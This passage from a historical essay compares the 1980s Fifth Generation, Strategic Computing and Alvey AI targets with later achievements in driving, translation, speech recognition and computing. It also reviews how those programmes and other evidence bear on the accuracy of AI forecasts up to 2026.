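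Stanley's team measured reliability by how far the car drove before a person had to intervene. The average was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. The car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without intervention. On this evidence, Stanley could probably have driven 50 km a few months before the race, but not much earlier.

The race was easier than the 1983 mission in some important ways. DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points marking the route, with the width of the corridor and a speed limit for each stretch, so the vehicles did not have to plan a route from a map. Satellite positioning largely replaced navigation by landmarks. Nothing on the course moved except the other competitors, and when Stanley caught up with one, officials stopped the other vehicle so that Stanley could drive round it. Stanley could not have coped with traffic or told tall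 grass from rocks.

Thrun and colleagues thought Stanley would probably have failed to finish if it had relied on satellite positioning alone to follow the centre of the supplied corridor. In the narrowest mountain pass, it drove on average 66 cm to the right of that centre to keep clear of a bank of earth.

The 1983 plan also required vision programs to handle "fixed and moving obstacles in the roadway" at up to 60 km/h. DARPA's next race, the 2007 Urban Challenge, put the robots among other vehicles. According to the Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log*, the team's car, Junior, drove 56 miles and came second, but its top speed was 30.3 mph (49 km/h) and it averaged 13.7 mph while running.

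The table counts DARPA's target of a driverless vehicle as met in October 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service near Phoenix to the general public with nobody at the wheel. If a human supervisor is allowed, the date could be as early as 1994 or 1995, when Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove cars through motorway traffic at well over 100 km/h. But an engineer sat ready to take over and sometimes did, whereas DARPA wanted a vehicle that could go where no soldier could help it. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. They show that the road part of the target was possible, but not that a vehicle could do the same in open country under fire.

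### Translation

JIPDEC never defined its 90 per cent accuracy, so it is impossible to say exactly when a machine achieved it. Google's neural translation system of 2016 is a reasonable benchmark because bilingual raters scored both its translations and human ones on a scale from 0 to 6. The system averaged 5.43 from English to Spanish, compared with 5.50 for the human translators, and 4.26 from Chinese to English, compared with 4.64.

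These average ratings are about 90 per cent of the maximum for Spanish and 71 per cent for Chinese. They do not measure the share of sentences translated correctly, but they show that the result depended on the languages. JIPDEC wanted a multilingual system from Japan, so English to Spanish is a generous test.

Translation with the system probably cost well under JIPDEC's limit of 30 per cent of the cost of human translation. If people retranslated a tenth of the text at the full rate and the machine's work was almost free, the total would be about 10 per cent. It would be higher if an editor had to read everything to find the faulty tenth. By 2026 general-purpose language models could also translate between many languages, and explain or revise the result when asked.

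### Conversation and streams of text

In the 1993 tests that Pallett and colleagues describe, people asked computers about flights among 46 cities. The best program failed on 13.2 per cent of the spoken questions it was supposed to answer. It failed on 8.9 per cent of questions that made sense alone and 17.5 per cent of those that depended on earlier questions, such as "what about the later one?" A conversation about a plan consists largely of questions of the second kind.

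These programs looked up answers but did not make plans. TRAINS-95 came closer to DARPA's 1990 milestone because it worked out railway routes with a person, who could object to a suggestion or change the goal. It covered only trains and a small map, but that was enough for "task-oriented" conversation, so the table gives a delay of about five years. If DARPA meant an assistant that could discuss the planning of a real naval battle, TRAINS-95 falls far short, and the arrival date moves to the 2020s.

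Understanding streams of text was harder because the subject could keep changing. DARPA sponsored tests in which programs read news stories and filled in forms about the events. In 1995 the best programs scored about 96 per cent at picking out names, but less than 60 per cent at working out who had done what in a story about management changes. DARPA's target for reading military text had been at least 95 per cent.

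By 2023 large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could summarise, compare and answer questions about long documents on almost any subject. They sometimes added details that were not in the documents, so whether they reached 95 per cent depended on the text and the question. The 30-year delay is therefore the least certain figure in the table. By 2026 AI agents could also carry out plans themselves by searching the web or running other programs, which went beyond the 1990 and 1993 milestones.

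### A trillion operations a second

ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, passed a trillion arithmetic operations a second in December 1996. DARPA had wanted a signal processor and ASCI Red was a general scientific computer, but both kinds of work are mostly multiplication and addition. It filled a large room and drew hundreds of kilowatts.

In 2008 the chip maker AMD sold graphics cards rated at a trillion operations a second, and a desktop computer containing one met the land vehicle's limits on size, weight and power. The rating was a theoretical maximum, so useful programs ran more slowly. The cards had hundreds of small processing units, so DARPA had been right that such speeds would need parallel processing, but video game players largely paid for the cards' development.

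### Learned from data or written by hand

The programs that met the speech, translation and text targets learned most of what they needed from data. Speech programs already worked this way in the 1980s. Google's translator learned from existing human translations, and language models learned by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. The people who produced the data supplied this knowledge without having to write it as rules.

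DARPA had expected its 1980s vehicle to need an expert system with 6,500 rules for navigation, but Stanley had no such system. It learned from a human driver how much to slow down on rough ground, and it learned during the race what safe ground looked like. Its lasers identified smooth ground nearby, and its program used the colours of that patch to recognise similar ground further ahead in the camera image. Stanley could therefore adjust when the light or the surface changed, which the earlier vehicle could not do.

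Engineers still wrote Stanley's steering method by hand:

steering angle = *ψ* + arctan(*kx*/*u*)

Here *ψ* is the angle between the car and its planned path, *x* is its distance from the path, *u* is its speed and *k* sets how sharply the car corrects. If *k* is 1 and the car is parallel to the path but 1 metre to one side, it turns its wheels 5.7 degrees towards the path at 10 metres a second, but only 1.4 degrees at 40 metres a second, because a sharp turn at that speed would be dangerous. The formula came from the geometry of a moving car, so deriving it did not require interviews with expert drivers.

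TRAINS-95 is the best evidence for hand-written knowledge. People wrote its grammar and methods for managing a conversation, although it relied on statistics to recognise speech and correct recognition errors. Like XCON and the Navy's language programs, it worked because it covered a narrow subject. None of the broad language targets in the table was met mainly with hand-written rules.

### Were the 1983 computing estimates right?

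DARPA's estimate that 10,000-word speech recognition would need 20 billion instructions per second was far too high. *Search Algorithms for Software-Only Real-Time Recognition with Very Large Vocabularies*, by Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues, reports that in 1993 BBN recognised continuous speech with a 20,000-word vocabulary in real time on a single workstation. The paper does not name the workstation, but a Hewlett-Packard data sheet (1992) rates one of the fastest of the time at 124 million instructions per second. If BBN's machine was similar, DARPA's estimate was about 160 times too high.

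The error is slightly larger for the vocabulary DARPA specified. Nguyen and colleagues found that computing time grew with the cube root of the number of words:

time = 0.04 × *V*<sup>1/3</sup>

Time is measured as a fraction of the length of the speech, and *V* is the number of words. Halving the vocabulary to 10,000 reduces the time by only about a fifth. The program would then have needed roughly 100 MIPS, or 1/200 of DARPA's estimate.

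Most of this saving came from a better search method. The program went through the speech twice:

1. It moved forward through the recording with a quick, approximate model and noted how likely each word was to end at each moment.
2. It moved backward with a slower, more accurate model and considered only the words that the first pass had found likely.

An ordinary search with a 20,000-word vocabulary took about 20 times as long as the speech itself. The backward pass took a sixtieth of the speech's length, so it was about 1,200 times as fast. Nguyen and colleagues added that DARPA had spent years funding special chips and parallel computers for speech, and that none of them had handled even a 1,000-word vocabulary in real time. As with ICOT's machines, ordinary processors had often overtaken the special hardware by the time engineers finished it.

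For driving, DARPA's lower estimate of 10 to 100 BIPS was about right. Stanley carried six computers with Pentium M processors but used only three to run its race software. If each performed 1.5 billion to 4 billion instructions a second, which is plausible for that chip, the three reached about 5 to 12 BIPS in total. All the equipment the team added used about 500 watts, half of DARPA's one-kilowatt limit. The higher estimate of 1,000 BIPS was around a hundred times too high for this race but may have been too low for city traffic. Computers sold for driverless cars in the 2020s are rated at hundreds of trillions of operations a second, although these operations are simpler than the instructions DARPA counted.

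DARPA estimated that handling language would require 1 billion operations a second and a vocabulary of 15,000 words. The systems that finally handled text on any subject needed far more computation. A language model performs about two operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each word or part of a word it produces. At ten words a second, a small model with 8 billion parameters needs at least 160 billion operations a second. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, needs at least 3.5 trillion.

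DARPA's estimates also covered only the computing power needed to run a finished program, because its planners expected people to supply most of the knowledge. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That would have taken about 10 million years at 1 billion operations a second, and about 10,000 years on the computer DARPA wanted by 1990, which was to perform a trillion a second.

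## How the programmes affected later AI forecasts

The programmes of the 1980s affected how governments funded AI. There is much less evidence for the common belief that their disappointments made later forecasters more cautious, partly because hardly anyone at the time recorded estimates of when AI would reach a particular ability.

### Names, tests and prizes

People were already talking about an "AI Winter" at the 1984 panel, before the three programmes had time to fail. The phrase later became a label for periods of history, and some histories date the first AI winter from about 1973, more than a decade before the panel (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). The spread of the phrase is therefore evidence that people remembered being disappointed, but not that the three programmes were the cause.

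Drew McDermott had also imagined researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and some did drop the term "artificial intelligence". In 2005 The New York Times reported that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided it for fear of seeming like "wild-eyed dreamers". At DARPA, Squires's unreleased 1989 plan put machine intelligence under "software". But researchers could drop the term and remain just as optimistic about the work.

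DARPA came to rely more on shared tests. It had introduced them for speech recognition while Strategic Computing was still running, so they were not simply a reaction to the programme's failures. The Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles went further by offering a prize, which meant DARPA did not have to predict when anyone would succeed. No vehicle finished the course in 2004, and DARPA did not award the prize that year.

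DARPA's cancellation of the Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1988 did not stop Congress from setting a new target date for unmanned military vehicles. In 2000, it set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA held the Grand Challenge partly to help meet this goal, which the armed forces missed by a wide margin.

The British government spent less on Alvey's successor, but the new programme's director defended the lower spending with an argument about collaboration between companies, not the prospects for AI.

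### Japan's next ten-year programme

MITI was planning a successor well before the Fifth Generation project ended. Westerners called it the "Sixth Generation", but the Japanese called it New Information Processing Technology and, from October 1991, Real World Computing. David Kahaner, an American mathematician working for the Office of Naval Research in Tokyo, attended a planning workshop in December 1990.

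In *NIPT Workshop (6th Generation Project)*, Kahaner (1990) explained that the aim was "soft" information processing that would cope with ambiguous, incomplete and changing information. The planners had no detailed goals and intended to keep their targets flexible. Most of the foreign guests thought major parts of the plan were very vague. When Kahaner asked whether "massive parallelism" meant anything more than neural networks, one Japanese researcher replied, "I hope so." Kahaner doubted that the American government would fund such a vague programme without significant changes. His doubt supports Cooper's view that DARPA needed definite uses and dates.

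In January 1992 MITI told foreign diplomats that the main goal of its new Real World Computing programme was not to develop a computer. In *MITI Briefing on Real World Computing*, Kahaner (1992) contrasted this with the "very sweeping promises" of the Fifth Generation project, many of which ICOT had not fulfilled. He wondered whether the new programme would also deliver little beyond the underlying computing technology.

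According to Kahaner, MITI said it avoided targets because it did not know the right approach to many of the problems. Different groups would therefore try competing approaches for the first five years, and MITI would then evaluate the results and choose among them. JIPDEC had proposed something similar in 1981, when it planned to begin with six computer designs and end with one or two. Kahaner does not report that the earlier project was a reason for avoiding targets, though MITI had had plenty of time to learn from it. Laws (1984), in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, summarised a newspaper report in which Fuchi said that the budget for vision, speech and translation had already been cut drastically.

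The new programme's goals were vaguer than the old one's but no less ambitious. Pollitzer (1992), a computer scientist at Imperial College, called its aim "very ambitious" because it was meant to give computers a human-like ability to process information. *Toward Flexible Intelligence* (Otsu, 1993) also described the goal as human-like. The planners still set numerical targets for hardware. They wanted a machine with about 10,000 processors in the first half of the programme and one with about a million in the second, compared with 512 in ICOT's largest machine.

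The programme's supporters hoped for $30 million to $40 million a year for ten years, and the total of $300 million to $400 million would have been close to the cost of the Fifth Generation project. Treleaven, one of the foreign scientists who evaluated that project, thought its plan was as relevant in 1992 as it had been in 1982, and he seems to have found the new documents similar. Companies were still interested in joining government projects, according to the newspaper story reproduced by San José State University.

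MITI had stopped promising that computers would have particular abilities by particular dates, but it had not become noticeably less hopeful about AI. The change made the programme harder to criticise for missing its goals. MITI may have been responding to embarrassment over the Fifth Generation project, but the only evidence for this is the timing and the contrast with that project.

### Researchers were already cautious

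Muehlhauser did his review for Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder that wanted to know when AI might match human intelligence. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He also considered how he might have reacted at the time to the optimists and their critics.

He concluded that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers had learned to guard against overoptimism by the early to mid-1970s, if not sooner. If he is right, the programmes cannot have caused this caution, because they began a decade later. In 1982 Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already warned *Fortune* magazine that a fad for AI could create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

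A 1972 survey also shows that many experts were cautious before the programmes began. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of a human adult. About 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005. Testing whether the three programmes changed expert opinion would require answers to the same question from shortly before they began and after they ended, and apparently nobody collected them.

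Muehlhauser thought the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems for narrow tasks, although he called the evidence mixed. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third, all based on trends in computing power.

His data therefore include none of the programmes' targets. The Fifth Generation project and Alvey appear only as background, in a textbook passage he quotes. The plans mostly support his interpretation, since they promised separate abilities such as translation and speech recognition. The clearest exceptions are JIPDEC's remarks about computers that would "approach" human intelligence and robots that would come close to it.

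At least one funder, Open Philanthropy, studied past AI hype and still planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016 (Karnofsky, 2016, *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### Collections of old predictions

The best-known statistical study of AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They used 257 predictions that two MIRI researchers had collected by searching the literature from 1950 onward. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

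Armstrong and Sotala separated plans from predictions with dates. A plan, in their sense, is a claim that if someone carries out a particular project, it will achieve a particular goal. This fits what JIPDEC and DARPA published. The three programmes' targets fall outside the study on two counts, because it left plans for later papers and its 95 predictions were all about human-level AI. The follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), covers five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, but none of the three programmes.

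The 2012 study is often cited for its finding that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, showed a similar pattern.

The other finding, that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Moravec and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong recounted the predictions using better categories, 36 per cent were still for 10 to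 25 years ahead.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 entries, predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it allowed was only 0.13. These figures do not show that the failures of the 1980s made forecasters more cautious, but they are a poor test of the programmes' influence because the dataset has so few predictions from the 1970s and 1980s. Many of its pre-2000 predictions date from the 1990s, after the disappointments.

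Only the six predictions made before 1980 stand out, because all six gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 per cent. This fits Muehlhauser's view that forecasters became more cautious in the 1970s, although the six predictions came from a small circle of people who may have influenced one another.

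### A Japanese comparison from 2026

In August 2026 Hideto Tomabechi, who worked on machine translation at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s and often visited ICOT, compared the Fifth Generation project with current Japanese research on quantum computers. According to InterFM's *生成AIの日本の歴史* (2026), a summary of his Tokyo radio programme on the history of AI in Japan, he thinks Japan finds it easier to pay for visible machines than for ideas, so hardware becomes a goal in itself. In his view, researchers should start with the mathematics, then develop the algorithms, and only then design hardware to run them.

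Some of his details are doubtful. He puts ICOT's budget at ¥10 billion to ¥15 billion a year, but its total budget was about ¥54 billion over 11 years, or less than ¥5 billion a year. His description of machines built to run Prolog fits the PSI workstations better than the parallel machines, which ran KL1.

Tomabechi also objects that Prolog uses first-order logic, whose statements are about things, such as "copper conducts electricity". People can reason about properties themselves, as in "conducting electricity is common to most metals", which is a statement in higher-order logic. This seems a smaller obstacle than the work of writing rules, because programmers can often treat a property as a thing and describe it in first-order logic.

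His main criticism is better supported. The foreign reviewers of 1992 also preferred ICOT's software to its machines, which ordinary processors soon caught up with. But later successes did not follow his recommended order either. The graphics cards that reached a trillion operations a second in 2008 had been developed largely for video games, not for an existing AI algorithm.

Tomabechi draws a lesson about what governments should fund, not about when AI will reach a particular ability. Arguments that AI forecasts are too optimistic usually refer to hype in general rather than to these programmes. By 2016, Muehlhauser had come across the view that current forecasts were probably too optimistic because AI had been overhyped repeatedly. Todd (2026) still called overhype "the usual complaint" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

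### From missed plans to current forecasts

The planners of the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing confidently set dates and missed most of them, but nobody can tell from this whether they were overconfident, because neither JIPDEC nor DARPA published how likely it thought it was to meet each date. If DARPA's managers had privately given each of ten milestones a 40 per cent chance of success, for example, they would have expected to miss six, and missing six would have matched their expectations.

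The plans also depended on money and effort. ICOT gave up most of its work on speech and translation, so it never tested whether a fully funded project could reach those targets by 1990. This only partly excuses the missed targets, because no other laboratory had a translator of the promised quality by 1990 either. Kahn had also asked his experts for dates that were ambitious but realistic, so Congress could reasonably treat them as expectations.

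Three failures are weaker evidence if they have causes in common. Statisticians can express this as an "effective" number of cases:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of programmes and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. With three programmes and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 3 divided by 2.6, or about 1.2. Nobody can measure the correlation from so few cases, but the programmes' shared origins and ideas suggest it was high.

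The failures that people remember are not a fair sample of the period's forecasts. The Fifth Generation project became famous because it was large, public and disappointing. Fewer people remember that planners of the time were sometimes too pessimistic. DARPA, for example, underestimated ordinary processors and greatly overestimated the computing power that speech recognition would need.

Armstrong and Sotala more usefully distinguish progress that comes from "grind" from progress that needs insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but not at predicting when someone will have a new idea. They also forecast better when they quickly learn whether they were right. In the 1980s speech recognition had a working method and regular tests while vision had neither, which may be why DARPA's dates for speech proved much more accurate than its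 dates for vision.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared recent forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that most made the opposite error, underestimating progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

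The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The estimate was 28 years too late, as far off as DARPA's forecast for driving in traffic, which was too early.

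Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for such errors. He had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. Other forecasters may have had the failures of the 1980s in mind, but neither of Todd's reasons involves them, so people can be too cautious for other reasons.

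Some forecasters underestimated AI progress much less than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The same group expected 60 per cent on a test of simple computer tasks, but the result was 72.6 per cent, and their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd had been more optimistic than most of his panel, yet he expected a lower FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 than the median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected for the end of 2025.

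Todd's results share some weaknesses with the evidence from the 1980s. One unexpected acceleration probably caused many of the errors, so they are not independent cases. Most of his examples are forecasts of test scores or revenue one or two years ahead, whereas JIPDEC and DARPA predicted working systems up to a decade ahead. Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic growth and employment by late 2026.

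Company leaders now have a motive to promise a lot, as DARPA's managers did, but their errors have been much smaller. Todd found that developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. He also reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. By the same measure, speech recognition advanced about 90 per cent as fast as DARPA had planned, taking ten years to reach a nine-year target. Automated driving in traffic advanced only about a quarter as fast as planned, taking 37 years instead of nine.

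These differences make it hard to derive a general correction for forecasts from the 1980s programmes. Someone who multiplied every planned period by four would have been nearly right about translation and driving, but would have expected DARPA's speech target to take 36 years when it took ten. The same rule applied to the 2024 survey would have put AI's first solution to a major open problem in mathematics more than a century away.
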